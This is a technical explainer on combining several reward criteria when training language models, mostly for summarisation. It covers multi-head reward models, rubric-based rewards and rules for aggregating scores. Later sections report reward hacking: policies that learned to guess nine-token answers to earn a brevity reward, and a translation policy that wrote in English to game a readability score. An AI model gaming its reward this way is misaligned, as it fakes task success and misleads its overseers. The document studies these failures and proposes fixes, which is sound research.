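The two kinds of head affect each other only through the network they share. If the model predicts too high a correctness rating for an answer, the update changes the features that $W_M$ uses, which the preference head also uses. This can improve the preference score if correctness matters to the people who made the overall judgements, or worsen it if the two losses change the features in conflicting ways. Zhang and colleagues prove that both heads become more accurate, but only under assumptions that include a non-negative overall relationship between ratings and preferences.

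After training, the system can use the preference score, the average of the attribute scores or the average of both. Using the preference score alone avoids having to weigh the attributes.

A weakness of this loss is that neither of its two parts has a weight, so the balance between them depends on the units of the ratings. With HelpSteer2's ratings on their original scale of 0 to 4, predicting the average for every attribute gives a squared error of about 4.7. Converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 divides this by 16, to about 0.29. A preference head that gives both answers the same score has a loss of 0.69 on either scale. The choice of units can therefore determine whether the network learns mainly from the ratings or mainly from the preferences. A developer can fix this by putting a weight on one part, but then has to tune it.

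Missing labels are easy to handle because each example is used only in the parts of the loss it has labels for. The rating part can also skip individual missing ratings, as ArmoRM does. When a dataset has ratings but no preferences, developers can create preference pairs from the average ratings, as Zhang and colleagues did with HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. These pairs add no new human judgement, and they depend on how the average weights each rating.

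Another option is to train on ratings first and then on preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) starts with a regression model, then continues training it on preferences with a Bradley–Terry loss that accounts for the strength of each preference. The resulting model scored 93.7% on RewardBench, a benchmark of how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The best models trained on only one kind of label scored 92.7% and 93.0%. This small gain suggests that ratings and preferences contain complementary information, even when both concern overall quality. It is not evidence for training on extra criteria, because the regression model predicted only helpfulness.

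### Stating the criterion in the input

A developer can use one output for all the criteria, instead of a separate head for each, by describing the criterion in words in the model's input. UniEval, which Zhong and colleagues trained on spoiled summaries, does this with yes/no questions. To score coherence, its input is the question "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", followed by the summary and the article. To score relevance, the question changes and a human-written reference summary replaces the article.

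The model is T5, a language model that generates text. The score comes from the probabilities that it gives to two possible answers:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" has 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. For fluency and consistency, UniEval scores each sentence separately and averages the results. In the earlier Harry Kane example, it gave the summary 0.92 for fluency and 0.04 for coherence, close to the experts' ratings of 1 and 0.

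UniEval's score can also be written in terms of logits, the raw scores from which a language model computes word probabilities. If $\ell_{\text{Yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{No}}$ are the logits of the two answers, the score equals $\sigma(\ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}})$. UniEval thus has in effect a single rating head, similar to those in the earlier designs, which computes $\ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}}$ from the model's features. The question changes the features that reach this head. A model with several rating heads has to fit the information for every attribute into one feature vector, whereas UniEval can compute different features for coherence and for consistency, but it has to process the summary again for each question.

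A natural way to train such a model is with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Zhong and colleagues first used this loss to train their model on about 186,000 yes/no examples from other tasks. These tasks included judging whether one statement follows from another, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a sentence opens a news article. The model then learned the summary criteria from the spoiled references.

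The model can still train on summaries with missing labels because each question about a summary is a separate example. A summary with a fluency label but no consistency label appears only with the fluency question. Adding a criterion requires a new question and examples with answers, but no new head. However, the questions share nearly all the model's parameters, so training on one can change the answers to another.

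### One model against four specialists

Zhong and colleagues measured this effect on SummEval. They trained four specialist models, each on one criterion, and compared them with a single model that learned all four criteria at once. They also trained a model on one criterion at a time, in the order coherence, fluency, consistency and relevance. At each new stage they replayed a random 20% of the data from earlier criteria to keep the model from forgetting them. The table shows Spearman rank correlations with experts' ratings. Each specialist's figure is for its own criterion.

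| Criterion | Specialist | All at once | In sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.546 | 0.495 | 0.575 |
| Fluency | 0.433 | 0.419 | 0.449 |
| Consistency | 0.472 | 0.435 | 0.446 |
| Relevance | 0.463 | 0.424 | 0.426 |
| Average | 0.479 | 0.443 | 0.474 |

Training on all the objectives at once lowered all four correlations. This is negative transfer, in which training on one objective makes a model worse at another. A shortage of data cannot explain the drop, because the joint model trained on 120,000 examples and each specialist trained on only 30,000.

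On average, sequential training recovered most of the performance lost in joint training. It beat the specialists on coherence and fluency but scored almost the same as joint training on relevance. Coherence accounted for about two-thirds of the total improvement over joint training.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning basic features of language before criteria that require more understanding. The later stages may instead have given the model more practice at coherence, because the relevance examples, which came last, contain foreign sentences much like those in the coherence examples. The amount of training also differed, with between 0.2 and 2 passes through the data for each criterion in sequential training and between 1 and 3 passes in joint training. This sequence worked better in the experiment, but the order may not be the reason.

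Four specialists are slightly more accurate on average than the sequential model, but the difference of 0.005 is too small to matter much, and the sequential model needs only a quarter of the storage. Using one specialist for all four criteria is clearly worse. The best specialist averaged 0.417 across them, and the consistency specialist scored only 0.176 on coherence.

A similar test on chatbot replies gave a somewhat better result for sequential training. The criteria were naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness, which is whether a reply uses a fact the model has been given. The specialists averaged 0.565 on their own criteria, the jointly trained model 0.535 and the sequential model 0.577. The sequential model scored higher than the specialist on groundedness (0.575 against 0.511) but lower on naturalness (0.514 against 0.547). In both tests, training on all the criteria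 at once gave the lowest average.

The preliminary tasks mattered more than the training order. Removing them lowered the sequential model's average on SummEval from 0.474 to 0.422, a larger drop than switching from sequential to joint training caused. For the consistency specialist, removing only the data on whether one statement follows from another lowered the correlation from 0.472 to 0.417. Extra training data can therefore help when the extra task requires the same skill as the target criterion. Judging whether one statement follows from another is very similar to checking a summary against an article, unlike recognising shuffled words.

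These results measure agreement with experts about finished summaries. A policy trained to maximize the scores could produce kinds of text that neither the experts' judgments nor the spoiled references cover.

### Reward models that read principles and rubrics

Newer reward models accept criteria that a person or another model writes, rather than using a fixed set of questions. *RewardAnything* (2025) defines the task as learning a scoring function $S(P, Q, X)$, where $P$ is a principle in ordinary language, $Q$ is the prompt and $X$ is the response. The principle can combine several criteria and rank them. For example, a principle for summaries might put accuracy first and use brevity to decide between equally accurate summaries. Because the trade-off is part of the input, a developer can change it without retraining the model.

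Other systems use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often one written for a particular prompt. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the criteria may come from people, from another model or from the reward model itself. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

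Here $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the score of output $y$ on criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) scores each criterion 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not, then normalises the total so that prompts with long and short rubrics are comparable. A rubric for the dating post might contain three criteria: the summary says that this is the man's first ever date (weight 3), mentions the beach (weight 1) and asks for advice (weight 2). The man's own summary meets only the last two, so its reward would be 3 out of 6, or 0.5.

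*Rubrics as Rewards* also describes a version in which a language model reads the whole rubric and gives one score. This needs only one judgement per response and no exact weights. However, it hides how the judge weighed the criteria against each other, and the judge's assessment of one criterion can more easily affect its assessment of another.

In ArmoRM's training data, a programming answer has no safety rating. A rubric for that prompt can avoid this gap by leaving safety out. However, there is usually no evidence that the judge assessed each criterion correctly, because most preference datasets record only which response was better overall.

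*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses such datasets. One model, the rubric generator, reads the prompt and writes the criteria. Another, the judge, reads the prompt, both responses and the rubric, then writes out its reasoning and picks a winner. The training signal is 1 if the judge's choice matches the human preference and 0 if it does not. This removes the need to label every criterion, but a judge can get the full reward with faulty reasoning. If it overlooks a false statement in one summary and then rejects that summary for being too long, its choice may still be correct. The judge is given several criteria but still learns from a single overall label, which remains ambiguous.

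A stronger language model can supply detail that a single preference label lacks. In *CDRRM* (2026), a smaller model learns to reproduce rubrics derived from a teacher model. The rubric generator reads the prompt and both responses, so it can write criteria about how the responses differ. The judge then learns from the teacher's written justifications for each preference, but it may also copy the teacher's mistakes.

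*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes STEP-GRM, which supervises both the writing of the rubric and the judgement on each criterion. It therefore needs labels on individual criteria, unlike the methods that train only on overall preferences.

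## Combining several scores into one reward

Reinforcement learning needs one number per output, so a developer with several scores has to choose a rule for combining them. Suppose two summaries of the same article have these ratings out of 5:

| | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Summary B | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Summary A is accurate and short but leaves out much of the article. Summary B covers more but has a small error and some padding. Neither is better on every criterion, so the rule for combining the scores determines which kind of summary the policy learns to write.

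### The weights hidden in pooled pairs

When a developer pools preference pairs from all the objectives, training weights the objectives implicitly. The weights depend partly on the number of pairs for each objective, as in the dating-post example, where repeating the conciseness label reversed the ranking. They also depend on difficulty, because each pair's pull on the scores is one minus the probability that the model gives to its label. Suppose the training set contains 9,000 topic pairs, whose labels the model already gives a probability of 0.99, and 1,000 faithfulness pairs, whose labels it gives only 0.70. The topic pairs have a total pull of 90 and the faithfulness pairs 300, so faithfulness accounts for 77% of the pull with 10% of the data.

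If training continues until the loss stops falling, the consistency of the labels also affects the weights. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of the criteria, and each pair differs by one point on a single criterion. If a share $q$ of the labels favours the higher-rated output, the loss is lowest when that criterion has a weight of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. That weight is 1.1 when $q$ is 75%, as it might be for human labels, and 4.6 when $q$ is 99%, which labels from a program can easily reach.

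If a program labelled completeness and people labelled the other two criteria, the pooled model would give a point of completeness about four times as much weight as a point of faithfulness. Summary B would then score 5.9 higher than A. With equally consistent labels for all three criteria, A would score higher. The extra weight on completeness comes entirely from its more consistent labels, not from what readers want. When pairs differ on several criteria at once, as real pairs often do, the number of pairs also affects the final weights.

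### Fixed weights

The most common explicit rule is the weighted sum, which becomes the plain mean when the weights are equal. Summary A beats summary B under the mean, 4.0 to 3.67. With a weight of 0.6 on completeness and 0.2 on each of the other two criteria, B wins 3.8 to 3.2. If the other two criteria share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once the weight on completeness exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43.

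A developer can choose the weights by hand or fit them to overall preferences. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained separate preference models for twelve principles, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy, on judgements by GPT-3.5-Turbo, then fitted their weights by logistic regression on human preferences. Only sycophancy had a negative weight, which indicates that people tended to prefer the more sycophantic response. Because the weight is explicit, a developer can set it to zero without collecting new labels. Setting it to zero slightly lowered agreement with the preference data, as one would expect if those preferences partly reward flattery.

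A weighted sum of scores is still a single reward function. As Williams notes, one suitably designed reward could give the policy the same signal, but it is often easier to specify a reward criterion by criterion.

### Trade-offs that fixed weights cannot reach

Suppose a third summary, C, has ratings of 4, 3 and 4. It is more complete than A and more concise than B, so neither of them beats it on every criterion. A reader who dislikes both A's omissions and B's padding might well choose C, but no set of weights makes it the sole winner.

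Averaging A's and B's ratings gives 4.5, 3 and 4, which are at least as good as C's on every criterion. C's weighted score therefore cannot exceed the average of A's and B's weighted scores, and at least one of those two scores must be as high as that average. Changing the weights moves first place from A to B without C ever coming first alone.

A weighted sum with only positive weights always selects an efficient outcome, but it can miss other efficient outcomes. With two criteria, each available output is a point on a graph. A choice of weights gives a set of parallel straight lines, each joining points with the same weighted score, and the output with the highest score is on the outermost line. As the weights change, the lines tilt and the outermost one touches different points where the boundary bulges outwards, but it never touches a point in a dent. *Which Preferences to Train On?*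 uses the standard term "supported" for the efficient outcomes that weighted sums can find.

A policy can partly get around this by writing summaries like A half the time and like B the other half. Its average ratings would then match or beat C's on every criterion, but each reader would still get either an incomplete summary or a padded one.

Finding even the supported trade-offs this way takes a lot of compute. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports that eleven runs for helpfulness and harmlessness, one per set of weights, took about 102 GPU hours, compared with 9 for a single policy that receives the weights in its prompt. It also tested summaries of Reddit posts, with one reward for stating the main point briefly and another for faithfulness. The two reward models' scores were nearly independent, so there was little trade-off between them. When objectives conflict this weakly, the choice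 of weights matters much less.

### Weights chosen for each prompt

ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 objectives and a frozen network, replaces fixed weights with weights that depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and much less when it asks for help with mathematics. Their gating layer takes the prompt's features $f(x)$ and outputs one weight per objective, with a softmax to make the weights non-negative and add up to 1:

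$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\big(f(x)\big)\, r'_k(x,y), \qquad r'_k = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

The second formula corrects for length. Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, and non-negative weights could not cancel this. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple $\lambda_k$ of the verbosity score from each objective, chosen so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback dataset. The correlation can return on other data, especially on the outputs of a policy optimized for high scores.

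The gating layer was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten preference datasets, while the rest of the model was left unchanged. Its weights therefore estimate how people trade off the criteria, and are as ambiguous as the overall labels they were learned from.

In the example, a gating layer might give completeness a weight of 0.6 for a legal document, where omissions are dangerous, and 0.33 for a light news story. B would then win for the legal document and A for the news story. The layer does not take the summaries as input, so all summaries of one document get the same weights. For any single document the rule is still a weighted sum, so C cannot win outright.

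ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its network. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning and from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult chat, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. Wang and colleagues did not compare the gating layer with fixed weights on the same 19 scores, so the gain could come from the attribute ratings, the length correction or the extra preference data as well as from the gating.

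### Rules that penalise imbalance

Other rules make a very low score on one criterion harder to offset with high scores elsewhere. The table shows the rewards for summaries A and B under several rules that Williams tested. Here $\bar r$ is the mean of an output's scores.

| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k$ | **4.00** | 3.67 |
| Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | $\sum_k w_k r_k$ | 3.20 | **3.80** |
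| Minimum | $\min_k r_k$ | 2.00 | **3.00** |
| Soft minimum, $T=1$ | $\sum_k r_k e^{-r_k/T} \big/ \sum_k e^{-r_k/T}$ | 2.27 | **3.42** |
| Mean minus variance, $\lambda=1$ | $\bar r - \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_k (r_k-\bar r)^2$ | 2.00 | **3.44** |
| Median | middle value of the $r_k$ | **5.00** | 4.00 |
| Geometric mean | $\big(\prod_k r_k\big)^{1/K}$ | **3.68** | 3.63 |

The seventh rule uses only the lowest third of the scores, which for three criteria is the minimum. A's weak completeness does not affect the median. Even a mild variance penalty changes the winner, since $\lambda$ only has to exceed 0.19.

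Several of these rules need scores on comparable scales. Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, so one of three scores may be the lowest only because its model's scores are centred lower than the others'. A geometric mean also makes no sense if some scores are negative.

In a 2024 comparison, Williams trained GPT-2-medium policies with the different rules and had GPT-4-Turbo compare their answers. The differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise, which is surprising given how often the rules disagree about A and B. The rules also predicted human preferences about equally well. One explanation is that pairs like A and B are uncommon. Ratings of different criteria tend to rise and fall together, and when one output is better on every criterion, most of these rules prefer it. The exceptions are the soft minimum and the variance penalty, which can prefer the worse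 output if the better one's scores are very uneven. The policies were also small, and larger policies or longer training could lead to bigger differences between the rules.

### Lowest score and gradient projection

The choice of method did affect training in summarisation. *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning* (Ryu, Do and colleagues, 2024) used PPO to train policies on UniEval's scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, each between 0 and 1. In its first method, MDO-min, the reward for each summary is the lowest of these scores. With the three ratings in the example, summary A would get a reward of 2 and summary B a reward of 3. The policy could increase A's reward only by adding the missing information, because making its sentences more accurate or concise would not raise the lowest rating.

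UniEval's scores all have the same range, but some are typically much higher than others. Before reinforcement learning, the summarisation model BART averaged 0.96 for coherence on news articles and 0.70 for relevance. MDO-min would therefore have trained it mostly on relevance at first.

The second method, MDO-pro, keeps the scores separate and combines their gradients instead. Let $g_k$ be the direction in parameter space that most improves objective $k$. Two objectives conflict when $g_p \cdot g_q < 0$, which means that a small step towards one makes the other worse. MDO-pro removes the conflicting part:

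$$g_p \leftarrow g_p - \frac{g_p \cdot g_q}{\lVert g_q \rVert^2}\, g_q$$

Suppose a policy has just two parameters, with a gradient of $(4, 0)$ for completeness and $(-1, 1)$ for conciseness. A small step along their sum, $(3, 1)$, would improve completeness but harm conciseness, because $(3,1)\cdot(-1,1) = -2$. Projection changes the gradients to $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 1)$, which add up to $(2, 3)$. This direction improves both scores, with dot products of 8 for completeness and 1 for conciseness. Completeness improves more slowly than under the plain sum, where its dot product was 12.

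With more than two objectives, a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. MDO-pro also produces no combined score, so it cannot rank two outputs or pick the best of $n$.

Ryu and colleagues first trained their models to imitate reference summaries, then ran reinforcement learning on 10,000 documents from each dataset and averaged the results over three random seeds. The table gives UniEval scores for the larger version of BART on BillSum, a dataset of US legislation.

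| Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
| Sum of the rewards | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.465 | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| Sum of the losses | 0.892 | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.878 |
| MDO-min | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.886 |
| MDO-pro | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.871 | 0.886 |

Adding the rewards together ruined fluency. It also lowered the average, which this reward was meant to raise. The optimisation therefore seems to have gone wrong, so the result is weak evidence about whether the average is a good goal.

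The average for summing the losses was only 0.008 lower than for the two specialised methods, and the KL penalty on drift may partly explain why. Each of MDO-pro's four losses includes its own KL penalty, whereas the summed reward has four scores and only one penalty. If the summed losses also had four penalties, those penalties would have kept the policy much closer to its starting point.

On news articles, MDO-min raised the smaller BART's average UniEval score from 0.867 to 0.885, and MDO-pro raised it to 0.891. Some increase was almost guaranteed because UniEval also supplied the rewards. QuestEval is a separate measure that checks whether questions about the document and the summary have matching answers. It rose slightly on BillSum, from 0.424 to 0.435 with MDO-min, but fell on news, from 0.594 to about 0.555 with both methods.

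Three experts rated summaries of ten bills and preferred both methods to BART alone. Their average rating for agreement with the source was 3.81 out of 5 for BART, 4.17 for MDO-min and 4.42 for MDO-pro. However, the average BillSum summary had shrunk from 73 words to fewer than 40, and none of the experts' four criteria covered whether important information was missing. Short, accurate but incomplete summaries like A could therefore have scored very well.

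### Hypervolume

MDO-pro has to compare the gradients of every pair of objectives, which Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, consider too expensive for large language models. Their alternative, hypervolume optimisation (HVO), combines the scores by multiplying them. It builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the policy writes several outputs for the same prompt. Each output's advantage, which controls how strongly training encourages it, depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

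$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

With the paper's default weights, HVO gives output $i$ this reward:

$$r_i = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \min\big(\epsilon,\; r_{ik} - \min_j r_{jk} + \delta\big), \qquad \delta = 0.1,\quad \epsilon = 0.99$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is output $i$'s score on criterion $k$, and $\min_j r_{jk}$ is the lowest score on that criterion in the group. The product is the volume of a box with one side per criterion. The length of each side is the output's lead over the lowest score on that criterion, plus a small constant. For a fixed total of side lengths, the volume is largest when the sides are equal, so the rule favours outputs with similar leads on all criteria.

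The starting corner of the box depends on the other outputs in the group, though. If A and B are the only two outputs and their ratings are divided by 5, A gets $0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.015$ and B gets $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.005$. A gets the higher reward because B has the lowest score on two of the three criteria. If we add a poor summary with ratings of 1, 2 and 1, the rewards become $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.081$ for A and $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.175$ for B, so B now ranks higher even though neither summary has changed. Groups in the experiment had eight outputs, which should make the ranking less erratic, but it still depends on the policy's other outputs.

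Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, an open language model, on UniEval's four scores. When these were the only reward, the summaries became much too short, so they added a term that rewards a compression ratio close to that of human-written summaries. The table shows the average UniEval score.

| Model | News | BillSum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 0.879 | 0.892 |
| Equally weighted sum, with GRPO | 0.922 | 0.912 |
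| HVO | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| GPT-4 | 0.921 | 0.904 |

HVO also produced more even scores. On BillSum, the weighted sum lowered consistency from 0.843 to 0.823, while HVO raised it to 0.853. For a summary of a law, that difference matters more than a slightly higher average. But UniEval again supplied both the reward and the evaluation scores, and no people rated the summaries. The paper does not make clear whether the weighted-sum policy was also trained with the length term, so some of HVO's advantage may come from controlling length.

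### When one objective varies more than another

Equal weights do not give objectives equal influence. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so a criterion on which the outputs differ widely can drown out one on which they are similar. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove this for large groups. When the scores are uncorrelated, the correlation between objective $k$'s score and the advantage is

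$$\frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that objective's scores. For standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The policy would learn almost nothing about the first objective, even though both have the same weight.

MO-GRPO standardises each objective within the group before adding them up:

$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{ik} - \text{mean}_k}{\text{std}_k}$$

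Two uncorrelated objectives now each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. Multiplying one objective's scores by ten does not change the advantage, which is useful when combining reward models from different sources.

Standardising also discards information about how much the summaries differ on each criterion. In a group containing only A and B, each criterion contributes +1 to the better summary and −1 to the other. The result is a majority vote, which A wins by two criteria to one. B's two-point lead on completeness counts no more than A's one-point lead on faithfulness. If the summaries in a group are almost equally faithful, tiny differences in faithfulness that may be noise have as much influence as large differences in completeness.

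Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The last column is how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translation to the untrained model's.

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to untrained model |
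|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO policy had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English. Similarly, when the target language was Chinese, 68.7% of GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% for the untrained model and 5.6% for MO-GRPO. Much of this happened because the readability score didn't check which language the output was in. After the researchers added a penalty for using the wrong language, GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2%, and its translations beat the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%.

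The researchers also tested MO-GRPO with one reward that favoured long answers and another that favoured answers near a reference length. Both scores stayed almost unchanged. The researchers call this the best behaviour when two important rewards conflict, but a policy that had learned nothing would have scored the same. MO-GRPO also gives every objective equal influence, which they acknowledge is unsuitable when one matters more than another, such as safety compared with style.

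### Reward hacking caused by the combination

A combined reward can fail even when each part measures something useful. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (October 2026), Li, Woo and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a response shorter than 200 tokens. The two goals are compatible because short correct solutions exist. The table shows the share of test problems that the models solved in at least one of four attempts, and the average response length for the larger model.

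| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Tokens, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Mean of the two | 0.138 | 0.220 | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 0.202 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 0.219 | 9 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 0.453 | 0.581 | 175 |

Under the first four combined rewards, the policies stopped reasoning and started guessing. A nine-token guess always earns the brevity reward and is occasionally correct, while a careful solution is long and sometimes wrong.

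Li and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple model of training with GRPO. One behaviour always earns the easy reward, and the other is an attempt at the hard one. Suppose either behaviour earns both rewards 10% of the time, and otherwise the harder behaviour earns the hard reward 90% of the time. The easy behaviour then earns an average total of $1 + 0.1 = 1.10$, and the harder one earns $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 1.01$. Under any rule that treats the rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one, training converges on the easy behaviour, even if the policy starts by favouring the harder one. The proof does not cover MO-GRPO or the minimum, although both failed in the experiment.

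Using the minimum score as the reward failed because a long correct solution scores zero for brevity, so its reward is zero, the same as a wrong answer's. Only short correct answers earn any reward, and a policy that cannot yet solve problems briefly produces them by guessing.

Giving brevity a small weight did not help much because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose none of eight responses to a hard problem is correct and only one is short. The short response gets 0.1 and the others get zero. After standardisation, its advantage is 2.65, the same as if brevity had a weight of 1. In a second experiment, where the extra reward was for giving a negative number as the answer, the 90–10 weighting was safe for the larger model (0.616) but failed badly for the smaller one (0.040), so a weight tuned on one model may not be safe for another.

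The last row of the table is their proposed solution, trust-anchored gating. It makes one objective the anchor and gives credit for the others only when the output satisfies the anchor. With one extra objective and the setting they used, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{anchor}} \cdot \frac{1 + R_{\text{extra}}}{2}$$

A wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer gets 0.5 and a short correct answer gets 1. The anchor is chosen by briefly training the policy on each reward separately and picking the reward that moves it least from the starting model, on the theory that a reward with an easy shortcut will cause a larger change. The anchor was correctness in every experiment, including programming tests, where an equally weighted sum had encouraged programs that were fast but wrong.

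Li and colleagues did not test summarisation, but summaries have a similar shortcut. A single accurate sentence is easy to write and could be rated 5 for faithfulness, 1 for completeness and 5 for conciseness, giving it a mean of 3.67, the same as summary B's. A gate could withhold credit for conciseness from any summary rated below 3 for completeness, including this sentence and summary A. But faithfulness is at least as good a choice of anchor, and they leave the case of several primary objectives to future work.

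## Faster learning in a summarisation experiment: topic, length and quality

When Zhong and colleagues trained one model on four criteria at once, it did worse on every criterion than a model trained on that criterion alone. In *Make The Most of Prior Data*, by contrast, Duy-Hung Nguyen and six colleagues report that their summariser improved faster when its reward model was trained on topic and length as well as general quality.

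In each interaction, the summariser writes two summaries of a new document, a reader picks the better one, and both the reward model and the summariser learn from the choice. Each interaction takes a reader's time, so the goal is to reach good summaries in as few interactions as possible.

### Three kinds of training triple

Before the first interaction, the reward model learns from triples $(D, S, S')$ of a document, a better summary and a worse one. Usually the better summary is a human-written reference and the worse one is machine-generated. In the researchers' quality triples, both summaries are about the same document and have similar lengths, so these triples don't directly train the reward model to penalise the off-topic or very short summaries that a summariser produces while it is still learning. The researchers therefore added a set of triples for each fault.

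| Objective | Better summary | Worse summary | Human work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | reference for this document | reference for another document, chosen at random | none beyond existing references, and machine summaries can replace both |
| Length | long machine summary | short machine summary | none |
| Quality | reference for this document | machine summary of similar length | a reference, or a person's choice between two summaries |

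For the dating post, a topic triple could pair the man's own summary with a summary of the post about wedding dresses. A length triple might pair a four-sentence machine summary of the dating post with a one-sentence one, and the program would label the longer one as better without checking their content. In a quality triple, the man's summary would count as better than any machine summary because it is the reference, even though the summary by OpenAI's policy described his dating history more accurately.

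The researchers also justify the length objective with evidence that people find longer summaries clearer and more informative. That evidence comes from an experiment on search-result snippets, in which the 53 participants preferred longer snippets but identified relevant documents about equally well at every length.

### A reward based on distance

The reward model turns the document and the summary into points in the same space and rewards summaries that lie close to their document. It first computes a list of features $f$ for each text, using a pretrained language model for the general meaning and a keyword extractor for the important terms. A small network, the encoder, then maps these features to a point $\phi$. The distance between document $D$ and summary $S$ is

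$$d(D,S) = \lVert \phi(D) - \phi(S) \rVert$$

Training should make this distance smaller for the better summary in each triple than for the worse one. The triplet loss requires the difference to be at least a margin $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{order}} = \sum_{(D,S,S')} \max\big(0,\; d(D,S) - d(D,S') + \alpha\big)$$

Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the better summary is at distance 0.4. If the worse summary is at distance 0.5, the order is right but the gap is too small, and the loss is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.1. If the worse summary is at distance 0.9, the same calculation gives −0.3, so the loss is zero and the triple no longer affects training.

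The Bradley–Terry loss never reaches zero, so thousands of easy topic pairs can keep shifting the scores even when the model already ranks them correctly. With the triplet loss, a triple stops affecting the scores once it clears the margin. This makes it safer to add many easy triples, but the objectives can still conflict, as in any pooled training set.

A second term in the loss makes the encoder half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the decoder has to reconstruct the original features from the encoder's output:

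$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{order}} + \sum_{z} \lVert f(z) - \text{decode}(\phi(z)) \rVert$$

Here $z$ ranges over all the documents and summaries. Reconstruction needs no preference labels, and it helps keep the encoder from discarding all but the few features that happen to separate the training triples. The researchers say it reduces overfitting when there are few examples.

Finally, the model converts the distance to a reward between 0 and 1:

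$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{d}}, \qquad r = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores over all document–summary pairs. If distances in the data ran from 0.2 to 1.4, summaries at distances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 would get rewards of 0.81, 0.71 and 0.36.

Under this design, a complete copy of the document would have a distance of zero, and no summary could score higher. A summariser that selects sentences could approach that score by selecting nearly all of them. The length objective also favours longer summaries, and none of the three objectives rewards concision.

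### The simulated readers

The summariser was BERTSUM, which is built on the 110-million-parameter version of the language model BERT. BERTSUM is extractive, so it selects sentences from the document instead of writing new ones, marking each sentence in turn as important or unimportant. The researchers first trained it on reference summaries, then improved it with PPO, using the reward model's score for the finished summary and a KL penalty at each sentence.

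The experiment used three datasets: BillSum, with 22,218 US bills; Reddit TIFU, with about 12,000 posts; and Livedoor, a set of Japanese news articles with three-sentence summaries by editors. The interactive stage used up to 320 documents from the validation data.

In place of human judges, an oracle compared the two summaries with the reference and chose the one with the higher ROUGE score. To imitate human error, it picked at random 10% of the time. Half of those random picks would be right by chance, so about 5% of the labels were wrong.

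### Accuracy against two earlier reward models

The researchers trained their reward model and two others on all three objectives, then measured how often each model scored the better summary higher.

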